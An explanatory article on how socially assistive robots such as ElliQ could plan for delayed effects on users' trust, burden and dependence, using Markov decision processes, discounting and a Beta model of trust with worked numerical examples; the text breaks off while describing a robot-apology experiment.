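# How Socially Assistive Robots Can Plan for Delayed Effects on Trust and Dependence

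## Socially assistive robots and the effects that arrive late

A socially assistive robot helps people mainly through social interaction. It talks, reminds, demonstrates and encourages, and does little or no physical work. *Defining Socially Assistive Robotics* (Feil-Seifer and Matarić, 2005) gave the standard definition, which distinguishes these robots from two other kinds. Powered wheelchairs and robotic arms help people through physical contact, and socially interactive robots hold conversations for their own sake. A socially assistive robot uses speech and gesture to help people make measurable progress in rehabilitation, convalescence or learning. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition and includes companionship among the purposes.

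Companionship for older adults gets most of the press. In dementia care, robots typically remind people whose memory is failing to take a tablet, come to lunch or get ready for an appointment. An early robot called Pearl helped older people keep to their schedules in this way. The third use is coaching or therapy at home. After a stroke, for example, a therapist may remind and coach a patient to keep using the weakened arm without ever touching it, and Feil-Seifer and Matarić thought a robot could do this work. A more recent robot coach, Gymmy, demonstrates physical exercises and sets memory and arithmetic tasks in between. In *Between Fear and Trust*, Zafrani (2022) followed 19 older adults who used Gymmy at home and found that they fell into two groups, "Fans" and "Skeptics". The Skeptics had voiced fear of robots before the study began.

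The benefits of socially assistive robots, such as regaining the use of an arm or feeling less lonely, build up over weeks, and so do some of the harms. A delayed effect is a change in the person that a robot's action causes but that appears only days or weeks later. These effects are hard to account for when a robot chooses its next action minute by minute.

### ElliQ

ElliQ, made by the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, is a tabletop companion for older adults. It looks like a small reading lamp with a swivelling head, beside a touch screen. Unlike a smart speaker that waits for a command, ElliQ starts conversations itself. Fortune (2026) reported that it can light up and talk when someone enters the room, suggest stretching exercises, remind the user about medication and help them contact relatives. Some users have had one since the 2019 test programme, long enough for slow effects to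 appear.

The Indian Express reported that a few thousand of the robots have shipped to older Americans since 2023, most of them through nonprofits and state health departments. New York's Office for the Aging announced in May 2022 that it would give away more than 800, according to WAMC (2023). State officials have since placed 900 and have a waiting list of about 300, according to CBS News' *AI, robotic companions helping senior New Yorkers feel less lonely*.

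*ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024) reports that users in the New York pilot interacted with the robot about 30 times a day, several days a week. Dor Skuler, the company's co-founder, has reported an average of 41 interactions a day for pilots in New York and Washington State. The state office also credits its companion technology with a 95% reduction in loneliness and isolation and an 80% increase in overall quality of life.

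The office's director, Greg Olsen, was already quoting the 95% figure for ElliQ in 2023. Broadbent and colleagues report that it was then based on a sample of 107 older adults who had kept the robot for at least 30 days. Taken literally, a 95% reduction in loneliness would mean that it had almost disappeared. Skuler says that more than 90% of users reported feeling less lonely, which is a much weaker result and probably the right reading of the state's figure too.

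These are programme data with no control group. Many users get an ElliQ at a low point, often after a husband or wife has died, and some would feel less lonely a few months later even without the robot. The sample also leaves out anyone who gave up within the first month. An earlier customer survey had further problems. Of the 278 users the company approached, 173 answered, and they had used the robot on more days than those who did not. ElliQ itself asked the questions, which is not a neutral way to find out whether people like having it around. Broadbent and colleagues, some of whom work for Intuition Robotics, themselves say that the robot needs randomised controlled trials.

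Comparisons of that kind exist for other robots, with mixed results. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older adults living alone, 30 with a care robot and 30 without, in which changes in loneliness, isolation and depression differed significantly between the two groups. The same review covers Hyodol, another socially assistive robot. Some groups of Hyodol users had lower loneliness and depression scores afterwards, but the differences were not statistically significant. A real benefit from ElliQ is therefore quite plausible, but the New York numbers are not enough to establish its size.

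A count of daily interactions is even weaker evidence. Suppose two women each exchange forty remarks a day with an ElliQ. One uses it to set up video calls with her daughter and to do a stretching routine she used to skip. The other has stopped marking her tablets on the calendar because the robot now keeps track of them, and she has let her weekly call to an old friend lapse. Their usage logs could look the same. Telling the two apart would require knowing what each woman did before the robot came and how she would manage without it, and the count includes neither.

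People can also keep using a robot for a long time whether or not it measurably helps them. *A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot* (2026) followed five women aged 85 to 90, with mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis, who lived with a small talking robot called RoBoHoN. They enjoyed the conversations, and four of the five wanted to continue after the 18 months, but standard psychological scales showed no consistent improvement. Five people are too few to show that the robot does not work.

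### Four delayed effects

Four kinds of delayed effect matter for such a robot, and any of them could make the daily count rise or fall.

A person's trust in a robot starts from expectations, which shift each time a reminder proves right or wrong. In their review of social robotics, *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025) note that bad experiences affect trust more than good ones. One wrong reminder about a tablet may therefore reduce trust more than several correct ones increase it.

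Burden, the strain of being prompted or interrupted, can also build up until the person responds less. ElliQ proposes a conversation or an activity several times a day, and some users found this surprising or annoying. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* reports harsher reactions from other studies of robots that speak first, which people found intrusive, patronising or a threat to their independence. Fading novelty can look much the same in the robot's log, since a joke that delights someone in the first week may go unnoticed by the tenth. A robot that has become a nuisance should speak less, but one that has become dull might do better with something new to say. A planner that treats dullness as burden will therefore quiet the robot unnecessarily.

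The third effect is dependence. The woman who no longer marks her tablets on the calendar has handed that task to the robot and, after enough weeks, may have lost the habit. This causes no problems while the robot works, and in the short run it even looks like success, since she misses fewer tablets and talks to the robot more.

Social robots can increase or reduce people's contact with others. *Finding ikigai*, a paper on robots and meaning in later life, lists a possible loss of human contact among the ethical worries about social robots, but also describes robots that remind people to join in with others. In the ElliQ customer survey, 56% agreed that the robot helped them connect to other people, compared with 80% who felt less lonely when it was with them. The gap matters because people can feel less lonely without seeing or speaking to others more often. A robot that makes a quiet evening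 less lonely might also take away the reason to ring a friend. Olsen says that the state intends the robots to complement human company, and one New York user told CBS News that hers was no replacement for family and friends. A loneliness score cannot show whether people keep up their contacts over the years.

### Trust, reliance and dependence

Everyday speech and some of the research don't distinguish between these three. Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a review that deals more with autopilots and industrial control systems than with robots, provides the usual definition of trust. Applied to a robot, trust is the person's attitude that the robot will help them reach their goals when they are uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is what the person does, such as following the robot's advice or leaving a task to it. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards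 it (trust), the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour (reliance) if circumstances allow. Other factors also influence reliance, such as workload, the person's confidence in their own ability, and the effort it takes to switch the machine on.

A person can therefore trust a robot without relying on it, perhaps because they like to do the task themselves, or rely on a robot they do not trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), on AI decision aids, notes that people may have to rely on a system they have little trust in. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) found a similar pattern in interviews with students, who trusted teaching assistants more than chatbots but took their questions to the chatbots, which were available at any hour and spared them the embarrassment of asking a person. The same could happen with a robot at home. A man who has twice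 caught his robot giving the wrong time for a pill may distrust it but still follow its reminders, because his own memory is worse and he lives alone.

This is why use is a poor measure of trust. Broadbent and colleagues suggest classifying "trust" in ElliQ by the frequency, variety, consistency and depth of a user's interactions with it. By that measure, the man with the unreliable robot trusts it a great deal, and so does the woman who abandoned her calendar. Her trust also appears to grow each time she gives up another habit.

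Dependence is reliance that has reduced the person's ability or readiness to manage without the robot. Heavy reliance alone does not qualify, since someone with advancing dementia may need a prompt for every meal because of the illness. The reliance itself must have caused the loss, so the evidence has to come from how the person manages when the robot is absent.

A more basic objection is that nobody really trusts a robot. Wacquez and colleagues argue on sociological grounds that trust between people is mutual, allows for betrayal, and gives each side claims on the other. A robot can disappoint its user but cannot betray them, so on this view the user merely relies on it, as one relies on a tool. This seems right for the fullest sense of "trust", but it makes very little difference to planning, which requires only some attitude that changes with experience and affects what the person does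 next. Wacquez and colleagues accept that people often react to a robot's failures much as they react to a breach of trust by another person.

### One reminder in planning terms

Suppose a robot can either remind a woman to take her pill at nine each morning or stay silent. It can base this choice on the time, whether she is in the room, and how she responded on previous mornings. A policy is a rule that turns such information into an action. "Speak at nine if she is in the room" is a crude policy.

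ElliQ uses a more elaborate policy, which Skuler outlined to investors at a trade show, according to The Indian Express. The software first estimates how likely the person is to respond, giving an availability score from 0 to 100. If the score is high, the robot talks. If it is a little lower, the robot may shift on the table, pulse its light or put something on the screen. The software also ranks a few dozen health goals, such as sleep, hydration, medication and contact with others, and picks one to pursue.

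The robot uses an availability score because it cannot observe the person's mood directly. A hidden state is a quantity that affects what happens but that the robot can only infer. Willingness to talk is a hidden state that changes by the minute. Trust, accumulated irritation and the strength of the woman's own habit of remembering are also hidden states, but they tend to change over weeks.

A reward is a number that designers assign to an outcome so that a program can compare actions. Here it could be 1 if the woman takes her tablet that morning and 0 if she does not. A myopic policy picks the action with the highest expected immediate reward and ignores later effects.

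An example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. At first, she takes the tablet on 9 mornings out of 10 if the robot speaks and on 8 out of 10 if it stays silent, since she usually remembers by herself. The myopic policy compares 0.9 with 0.8 and speaks, and it does so every morning. Suppose the daily reminders slowly irritate her and her own habit fades. After sixty days, she takes the tablet on only 7 mornings out of 10 with a reminder and on 3 out of 10 without one.

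If the decline is steady, she takes an average of 0.8 tablets a day over the sixty days of reminders, or 48 in total. She would also have taken 48 if the robot had stayed silent and left her habit at 8 out of 10. After that, she would take one more tablet every ten days with the silent robot than with the reminding one. The myopic policy cannot account for this because each reminder does its harm on later mornings. On day sixty-one it compares 0.7 with 0.3, which favors a reminder more strongly than the comparison on the first day did, because its own reminders have weakened her habit.

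It is hard to tell from outside whether ElliQ's software is myopic in this sense. The software is proprietary, and Skuler's account covers how it weighs goals from moment to moment, but not whether it considers effects several weeks away. Planning further ahead would not solve everything for the woman with the tablets. If her robot breaks down on day sixty-one, she will take her tablet on about three mornings in ten, but a reward that counts only tablets taken does not reflect that risk while the robot keeps working.

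## Planning over weeks: states, time horizons and discounting

To avoid weakening the woman's habit, her robot would need a model of how today's reminder affects later mornings. The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which represents repeated choices whose results depend partly on chance. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) extends it to hidden states such as trust. Garcia (2016), in *Multimodal Human-Robot Interaction Using Gestures and Speech Recognition*, describes both models and uses them to build a robot therapist.

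### The Markov decision process

An MDP has four parts:

- S, the set of states. A state s contains everything about the present situation that affects what happens next.
- A, the set of actions a open to the robot.
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that the next state is s′ if the robot takes action a in state s.
- R(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s.

The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If three weeks of nagging affect how a person responds today, the designer therefore has to include a state variable that captures that history.

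The value of a policy, V(s), is the total reward the robot can expect if it starts in state s and follows the policy from then on, with later rewards counting for less:

V(s) = expected value of R₀ + gR₁ + g²R₂ + g³R₃ + …

Here R₀ is the reward now, R₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor g is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with the same reward now. At g = 0, the myopic policy has the highest value.

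The weights 1, g, g², … add up to 1/(1 − g), which is the effective horizon. It is 2 steps at g = 0.5 and 20 steps at g = 0.95. This is a sensible measure because a robot with a 1 − g chance of being permanently switched off after every step would act for 1/(1 − g) steps on average. Rewards beyond the horizon still count. At g = 0.95, they carry about 36% of the total weight.

The best achievable value satisfies the Bellman equation:

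V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + g Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) ]

The sum runs over all possible next states s′, and maxₐ means "for the best action a". The equation splits the value of a state into the reward for the next action and the discounted value of wherever that action leads. A computer can solve it by starting with arbitrary guesses for V, computing the right-hand side, using the results as the new guesses, and repeating until the values barely change. For a fixed policy, the same equation holds without the maximum.

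### Pushing or offering

In a small example with invented numbers, a robot each day either pushes a man to go for a walk or only offers him one. His goodwill towards the robot is either high or low, and the reward is 1 if he walks and 0 if he does not.

| Goodwill today | Action | Chance of a walk | Chance of high goodwill tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Push | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| High | Offer | 0.6 | 0.98 |
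| Low | Push | 0.3 | 0 |
| Low | Offer | 0.2 | 0.10 |

Pushing gets more walks today whatever his mood, so a myopic robot always pushes. Under that policy low goodwill never recovers, and its value follows from V(low) = 0.3 + gV(low), which gives V(low) = 0.3/(1 − g). That is 0.6 at g = 0.5 and 6 at g = 0.95. For high goodwill:

V(high) = 0.8 + g[0.8V(high) + 0.2V(low)]

V(high) = [0.8 + 0.2gV(low)] / (1 − 0.8g)

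At g = 0.5 this is 0.86/0.6 = 1.43. At g = 0.95 it is 1.94/0.24 = 8.08.

If the robot always offers, goodwill can move in both directions, so there are two equations to solve together:

V(high) = 0.6 + g[0.98V(high) + 0.02V(low)]

V(low) = 0.2 + g[0.10V(high) + 0.90V(low)]

Let D be the difference V(high) − V(low), in other words what high goodwill is worth. Subtracting the lower equation from the upper one gives D = 0.4 + 0.88gD, so D = 0.4/(1 − 0.88g). The upper equation then becomes:

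V(high) = (0.6 − 0.02gD) / (1 − g)

At g = 0.5, D is 0.714 and V(high) is 1.19. At g = 0.95, D is 2.44 and V(high) is 11.07. So starting from high goodwill, pushing is better at the lower discount factor (1.43 against 1.19) and much worse at the higher one (8.08 against 11.07), even though the assumptions about the man are the same in both calculations.

The reason is clearer when walks are counted without discounting. A robot that always pushes loses the man's goodwill after five days on average, and then gets three walks in ten days. One that always offers keeps his goodwill for 50 days on average, can win it back after losing it, and in the long run gets slightly more than five walks in ten days. Over the first week, pushing yields 4.08 expected walks and offering 4.06, so a one-week pilot study would have found almost no difference between the two robots. Over thirty days, pushing yields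 11.5 expected walks and offering 16.5.

If the robot may choose a different action in each state, the best policy under the Bellman equation is to push in both states when g is below about 0.77 and to offer in both when g is above about 0.81. Between these values, the best policy is to push while goodwill is high and offer while it is low. An effective horizon of a little over five days is therefore long enough, and a longer one gives the same policy. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) measures the losses of short-sighted planners against a threshold of this kind, the Blackwell horizon.

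Raising the discount factor g a little does not always move a policy towards the one that is best in the long run. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a toy problem in which one branch is best for very small and very large discount factors, and the other is best for values in between.

### When the robot cannot see goodwill

A real robot would not know whether the man's goodwill was high or low. A POMDP adds two parts to the MDP for this: a set of observations o, and the probability P(o | s′, a) of observing o when action a has led to state s′. Instead of a known state, the robot works with a belief b, which gives a probability b(s) for every state. After each action and observation it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

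b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum over the old states s gives the probability of each new state s′ after the action. Multiplying by P(o | s′, a) gives more weight to states in which the observation is more likely, and dividing by P(o | b, a), the overall probability of that observation, makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

Suppose the robot is 90% sure that the man's goodwill is high, and pushes. The chance that it is still high the next morning is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. When the robot says good morning, the man gives a curt answer. Suppose he does this on 2 mornings in 10 when his goodwill is high and on 6 in 10 when it is low. The new belief in high goodwill is (0.2 × 0.72)/(0.2 × 0.72 + 0.6 × 0.28), or 0.46. One push and one curt answer have taken the robot from near certainty to roughly even odds. (Whether he went for the walk is evidence too, and a full model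 would include it.)

The Bellman equation now applies to beliefs:

V(b) = maxₐ [ R(b, a) + g Σ P(o | b, a) V(b′) ]

R(b, a) is the average reward over the states, weighted by the belief. The sum runs over the possible observations, and b′ is the updated belief after each one. Because V depends on the belief, an action can be worthwhile just for what the robot learns from it. For example, Garcia's robot therapist, which encourages a patient through exercises, can ask how tired the patient feels. Asking reduces the reward by 0.2. Declaring the patient tired or energetic adds 0.19 if the robot is right and subtracts 0.57 if it is wrong, so a declaration has a positive expected reward only when the robot is more than 75% sure.

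Heavy discounting can remove a robot's reason to ask questions. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compared a planner that values information with one that values only reward, using simulated test problems without people. On two problems that required several observations, the planners behaved identically at g = 0.9. At g = 0.99, the information-seeking planner succeeded more often, by 7 percentage points on one problem and 22 on the other. A short-sighted robot could therefore push the man too much and also never find out that he minds.

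### Three ways to make a robot far-sighted

Designers can lengthen the horizon, add a hidden state for the relationship, or charge the robot a penalty that stands in for later costs.

A designer can lengthen the planning horizon by changing one number, the discount factor g, but this won't change the robot's choices if the state leaves out what its actions change over time. Suppose the designer of the walking robot had left out goodwill and recorded only that a push works 8 times in 10 and an offer 6 times in 10. Pushing would be worth 0.8/(1 − g) and offering 0.6/(1 − g), so the robot would choose pushing at every discount factor.

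A long horizon also magnifies errors in the model. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) discusses a finding by Jiang and colleagues that a planner that learns its model from little data does better with a smaller discount factor than the one used to evaluate it, and that the best discount factor rises as the model improves. *POMRL* (2022) likewise finds that the best effective horizon grows with the amount of data. This is a problem for a home robot, which has seen only about twenty day-to-day changes after three weeks. In *HaM-World* (2026), which tested a planner on four simulated control tasks, the best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps. Looking 20 steps ahead reduced performance on three of the four tasks, by 9% to 86%.

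A planner can include the missing variable as a hidden state. Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, did this for a simulated AI adviser, with no robot and no human data. Their hidden state is engagement, the probability that the person follows the advice. In the main simulation, unneeded advice cuts engagement by 30%, and advice that prevents a mistake closes 30% of the gap to full engagement. The reward counts only correct decisions, with no penalty for excess advice. Over 100 decisions, with g = 0.95, the planner learned to withhold advice in familiar situations, and the simulated person got 91% right, compared with 85% under constant advice and 77% with no advice.

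The planner's lead over constant advice was smaller in the wider set of simulations, 86.6% against 83.6% at the standard settings. The lead vanished when the person was right only 80% of the time in familiar situations, because the best policy was then to advise constantly. The method is promising, but the result depends on how people's engagement actually rises and falls, which Steyvers and Mayer leave to future behavioural studies. If the planner's model of engagement is wrong, a long planning horizon will not correct it.

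Measuring a hidden state can burden the person being measured. Morão Patrício and Jamshidnejad (2025), in *Leveraging Systems and Control Theory for Social Robotics*, fitted a model of beliefs, goals and emotions to each of ten adults who solved chess puzzles with a small humanoid robot called Nao. To fit the models, they asked participants to rate their own mental states twice per puzzle in the first two sessions, limiting the number of questions to avoid distracting them. Even so, they had to simplify the model before the robot could use it. Few people would tolerate that much questioning at home for weeks.

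A robot that models a hidden state also has to plan far enough ahead for changes in that state to affect its choices. With a discount factor of g = 0.5, the walking robot can have a perfect model of goodwill and still push every day.

The remaining option is to penalize pushes. At g = 0.95, a push when goodwill is high makes losing it 18 percentage points more likely than an offer does. Goodwill is worth 2.44, so the push lowers expected later reward by 0.95 × 0.18 × 2.44, or 0.42. If the designer subtracts 0.42 from the reward for each push, even a myopic robot will value a push at 0.38 and an offer at 0.6, and so will offer. The robot needs little computation to make this choice, but the designer has to solve the long-horizon problem first to find the 0.42.

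In practice, designers guess the size of the penalty. Andriella, Falcone and Rossi (2024), in *Enhancing Robot Assistive Behaviour with Reinforcement Learning and Theory of Mind*, built a robot that gives hints in a memory game. Before the player turns the first card of a pair, the robot earns the most reward for giving no help, and the researchers tuned the reward amounts in simulation to protect the player's concentration. A guessed penalty fails when the person differs from the one the designer had in mind. If a man does not mind being pushed at all, a penalty of 0.3 would mean two fewer walks every ten days for no benefit. In *Reward Tweaking* (2020), a program learns the altered reward instead, but learning it became harder as the discount factor fell, which is when a substitute for foresight is most useful.

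A hidden state with a moderately long horizon seems the best of these choices for effects that last weeks, provided someone has measured how the state changes. Until then, a penalty is a reasonable stopgap because a designer can at least see its value and argue about it.

### Decisions by the minute, effects by the week

The walking robot makes one decision a day, but planning is harder for a robot that decides more often. A companion robot may decide every minute whether to speak. To give tomorrow a weight of 0.95, it would need a discount factor of about 0.99996 per minute, and its effective horizon would be about 28,000 steps instead of 20. Learning algorithms struggle at much shorter horizons. In a simulated task in *Reward Tweaking*, a standard algorithm failed once the discount factor went above 0.99, an effective horizon of 100 steps, or less than two hours at one decision a minute.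 Having so many steps between an action and its result also makes credit assignment harder, which is the problem of working out which earlier action caused a later result.

Hierarchical planning splits the problem into levels. *Faster Approximate Dynamic Programming by Freezing Slow States* (Wang and Jiang, 2023) studies problems in which part of the state changes quickly and part slowly. Its method holds the slow part fixed while planning a block of T fast steps. An upper level then treats the whole block as one step, lets the slow part change, and discounts the next block by gᵀ, where g is the discount factor per fast step. With one-minute steps and one-day blocks, T is 1,440. A discount factor of 0.99996 per minute then becomes about 0.95 per day, so the upper level again has a planning horizon of about 20 steps.

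Wang and Jiang tested this method on queues, energy markets and a general class of problems that includes machine maintenance, but not on robots. The method found good policies with much less computation than standard methods. Ignoring the slow state gave particularly poor results. For a companion robot, the slow state would be goodwill, trust or habit, and the fast state would be whether the person is in the room and free to talk.

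In Wang and Jiang's simplest case, the slow state is something like the weather or a price, which the planner cannot influence. The method is harder to apply to goodwill because the robot's actions change it. If the lower level treats goodwill as fixed for the day, its plan will leave out the effect of prompts on goodwill, and the robot will prompt at every opportunity. The upper level therefore has to restrain the lower level, for example with a limit of three prompts a day or a penalty for each prompt. This would again be a penalty, but the upper level could recalculate it as its estimate of goodwill changed.

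A hierarchy can also divide a problem by task instead of by time, as it did in Pearl, the reminder robot of the Nursebot project. In *Policy-contingent abstraction for robust robot control*, Pineau, Gordon and Thrun arranged Pearl's actions by hand into subtasks such as giving information or guiding someone. Their program solved the lowest subtasks first and then treated each solution as a single action at the level above. It found a policy for a POMDP with 576 states in 18 minutes, whereas an exact method completed only two rounds of updating in 24 hours. However, the program solves each subtask without regard to the context in which the robot will use it, so the reminder subtask does not account for any harmful effects a reminder has later in the week.

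### How far ahead assistive robots have planned

Pearl had two planners. The POMDP controller handled conversation and movement. In one complete interaction, which took about twenty decisions, the robot went to a resident's room, reminded her of a physiotherapy appointment, took her there, gave her the weather forecast and returned to its charger. The model gave large rewards for delivering information correctly and reaching the right place, so the controller planned to finish the errand. *Towards robotic assistants in nursing homes* (Pineau, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2003) describes the other planner, Autominder, which kept a schedule of the person's daily activities and decided when to issue reminders. Its stated aims included not annoying users or making them overly reliant on the system. This is an early recognition of burden and dependence, but Autominder's model tracked which of the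 day's activities the person had done, not how their reliance changed from day to day.

Most later planners look less far ahead. Garcia's robot therapist makes a decision every five seconds with g = 0.9, which gives an effective horizon of ten decisions, or about 50 seconds. That is long enough to take into account a patient getting tired, but too short to take into account daily encouragement becoming annoying. Andriella and colleagues used g = 0.8 for the memory-game robot, a horizon of about five decisions in a game that lasts around five minutes. They trained it with a simulated player who accepted every hint, so the robot could not learn in training that players might tire of hints.

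*Using AI Planning for Managing Affective States in Social Robotics* (Lindsay, Ramírez-Duque and colleagues, 2024) describes planning for a delayed effect within a single hospital visit. The robot supports children while a clinician inserts an intravenous line. In the model, the start of the procedure adds 5 points of anxiety if the robot and child have made no plan for it, and 2 if they have. The researchers generated one plan to maximise engagement and another to minimise anxiety. In simulation, the engagement plan filled the waiting time with distractions such as dancing and worked well at first, but it left the child more anxious once the procedure began. The anxiety plan used that time to practise breathing and was less entertaining. The trade-off is the same as the one between pushing and offering, but it happens over minutes instead of days.

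Morão Patrício and Jamshidnejad's chess robot plans a set number of steps ahead, called the prediction window, to choose how difficult the next puzzle should be and whether to entertain the player briefly, for example with a dance. Engagement was 16% higher on average than with a simpler controller. But each participant used the planning version for only 35 minutes, so the trial could not show whether the benefit would last.

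| Planner | What it decides | How far ahead it plans | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl's controller, Pineau and colleagues | Talk and guidance | One errand | 12 scenarios with six residents |
| Autominder, Pineau and colleagues | Reminders | The day's schedule | The same scenarios |
| Robot therapist, Garcia | Encouragement during exercise | About 50 seconds | Four experiments in a test apartment |
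| Hospital robot, Lindsay and colleagues | Distraction and calming | One procedure | Plans compared in simulation |
| Memory-game robot, Andriella and colleagues | Hints | About five decisions | 56 visitors to a technology fair |
| Chess robot, Morão Patrício and Jamshidnejad | Puzzle difficulty and entertainment | Within one session | Ten adults |

None of these planners covers several days, though Autominder's daily schedule comes closest. A multi-day planner may still exist. *Communicating Complex Decisions in Robot-Assisted Therapy* (Bettosi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) surveys decision-making methods in therapy robots but does not give their planning horizons. Some of those robots worked with people for a long time, including one in a cardiac rehabilitation study that ran for two and a half years and one that adapted its feedback to autistic children over long-term use.

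A robot can adapt over months without planning months ahead. It can revise its estimate of what works every evening for a year and still choose each prompt for its effect in the next minute. For therapy that lasts months to years, Bettosi and colleagues recommend reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy from rewards, because it can optimise for long-term reward. Reinforcement learning does this only if the designer sets the discount factor high enough and includes in the state whatever changes over those months.

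## How trust in a robot rises, falls and recovers

Trust also changes over those months. The walking example used made-up probabilities that the robot would win or lose a man's goodwill, but planning for a real home requires measured ones. Researchers have tracked how trust responds to a robot's successes, failures and apologies, though mostly in young adults and within an hour or two.

### Measuring trust

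Questionnaires are the most common measure of trust, but they vary widely. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), a systematic review of human-robot interaction (HRI) research, found that 26.5% of studies used questions the researchers wrote themselves and 20.6% used validated scales. Another 23.5% combined methods, such as questionnaires and observations of behaviour.

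Even validated scales can measure different things. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment that used two. People used one to judge the robot's performance, for instance by estimating what percentage of the time it was reliable, and the other to rate how the interaction felt, such as whether the robot's movements made them uneasy. Someone who finds a robot accurate but unsettling would score high on the first and low on the second. Both scales also rely on memory. That matters little ten minutes after an experiment, but someone who fills one in after three weeks has to sum up dozens of the robot's reminders, and a mistake from the night before may outweigh two weeks of good performance.

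A single questionnaire at the end also doesn't show whether trust is rising or falling. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, call this the "snapshot" view. Two people may give the same score on the last day when one is warming to the robot and the other is about to stop using it.

A researcher can see whether trust is rising or falling by asking one short question about it after every few events. In a home, though, these questions burden the person, and people who are losing patience with the robot will probably stop answering first, which would make average trust look higher than it is.

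Behaviour can be easier to record for weeks because nobody has to answer questions. Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, list response times and the choice to delegate a task among the behavioural signs of trust. They also mention heart rate, eye movements and brain activity, but note that these signals are hard to interpret. However, behaviour measures reliance, which can change while trust stays the same. For a home study, the best compromise is probably to collect a short trust rating every week or so and interpret it alongside a record of what the person did.

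### The Beta model

Guo and Yang's answer to the problem of constant questioning is to infer trust from the robot's record of successes and failures, with only an occasional rating as a check. They treat trust as a number between 0 and 1 and describe it with a Beta distribution, a curve whose shape depends on two positive numbers, a and b. Its mean is:

mean trust = a / (a + b)

Here a stands for the evidence in the robot's favour and b for the evidence against it. Their starting values represent what the person believed beforehand. A success adds s to a, and a failure adds f to b. The values of s and f differ from person to person, but f is usually larger than s.

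Suppose a woman starts with a = 8 and b = 2, and her robot reminds her to take her tablets. With invented gains of 1 for a correct reminder and 4 for a wrong one, her trust changes as follows:

| Situation | a | b | Mean trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| After one correct reminder | 9 | 2 | 0.82 |
| After one wrong reminder instead | 8 | 6 | 0.57 |
| After the wrong reminder and 16 correct ones | 24 | 6 | 0.80 |
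| Start, with a longer history | 40 | 10 | 0.80 |
| After one wrong reminder | 40 | 14 | 0.74 |

The model reproduces three patterns that earlier experiments found. One is that trust is continuous, meaning its present level depends strongly on its previous level, because each event only adds to the existing value of a or b.

Trust also shows a negativity bias. The wrong reminder lowers the woman's trust by 0.23, while a correct one raises it by 0.02. The larger gain for failures explains only part of this difference. If both gains were 1, a wrong reminder would still lower her trust to 0.73, because trust at 0.80 has more room to fall than to rise. The bias can reverse when trust is very low, because trust then has more room to rise. With a and b adding up to 10, and gains of 1 for successes and 4 for failures, a success changes trust more than a failure does once the mean is below about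 0.24.

Finally, trust stabilises as a and b grow, because each new event changes their ratio less. This is why the same mistake lowers the trust of the woman with the longer history only to 0.74. If the robot is right a constant fraction r of the time, mean trust settles at rs/(rs + (1 − r)f). With these gains, mean trust in a robot that is right nine times in ten settles at 0.69. Keeping it at 0.80 takes 16 correct reminders for every wrong one.

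A long history doesn't shorten the recovery, however. The woman who starts with a = 40 and b = 10 also needs 16 correct reminders to get back to 0.80, because a must grow four times as much as b to restore the old ratio. Recovery takes longer when trust starts higher. If trust was 0.90 before a single mistake, returning to that level takes 36 correct reminders.

The model does not include calendar time, so a week of silence changes neither a nor b. Sixteen correct reminders have the same effect whether the robot gives one a day for just over two weeks or one a month for sixteen months. In Guo and Yang's example for the home, a robot gives an older person a monthly reminder about a check-up that the doctor has since moved. The order of events also makes no difference, so in June a mistake from March counts as much as one made that morning.

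A designer could add forgetting by shrinking a and b by, say, 2% a day. Mean trust would then stay the same during a silence, but the next event would move it further than it would have before the silence. After eighty quiet days, the woman with the long history would be back to about a = 8 and b = 2, and one mistake would again lower her mean trust to 0.57. This is plausible, but someone would have to check whether people forget this way.

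Guo and Yang tested their model on data from 39 people, with an average age of 24, who ran a simulated surveillance mission with four drones. The drones flagged possible threats and were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Each person completed 100 trials in about an hour and rated their trust after every one. To predict one person's ratings, the researchers used data from the other 38 people, along with that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating afterwards. The model's typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. Their model's error rose to 0.085 when it received only every 25th rating.

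The model did not fit everyone. Guo and Yang call the people who followed it "Bayesian decision makers", and distinguish them from "oscillators", whose trust swung widely, and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low whatever the drones did. Four of the 39 reported very low trust almost throughout. A companion robot that treated every user as a Bayesian decision maker would keep predicting that a disbeliever's trust would rise.

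Guo and Yang also assume that the robot's reliability is constant and that the person sees at once whether it succeeded. The second assumption doesn't hold in their own example, where the wrong reminder looks like a success until the patient arrives at the doctor's office and learns of the mistake.

### Apologies, explanations and second chances

The Beta model does not account for anything a robot might say after a mistake. Naderi and colleagues tested whether an apology helps, using a four-legged robot with an arm, a small screen and a speaker. Thirty university students each spent 90 to 120 minutes with it on two tasks modelled on construction work. In one, the robot fetched foam bricks for a small wall, and in the other it went to count the bricks in a storage area. In each task, it succeeded once and showed a happy face, then failed, then showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a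 second chance.

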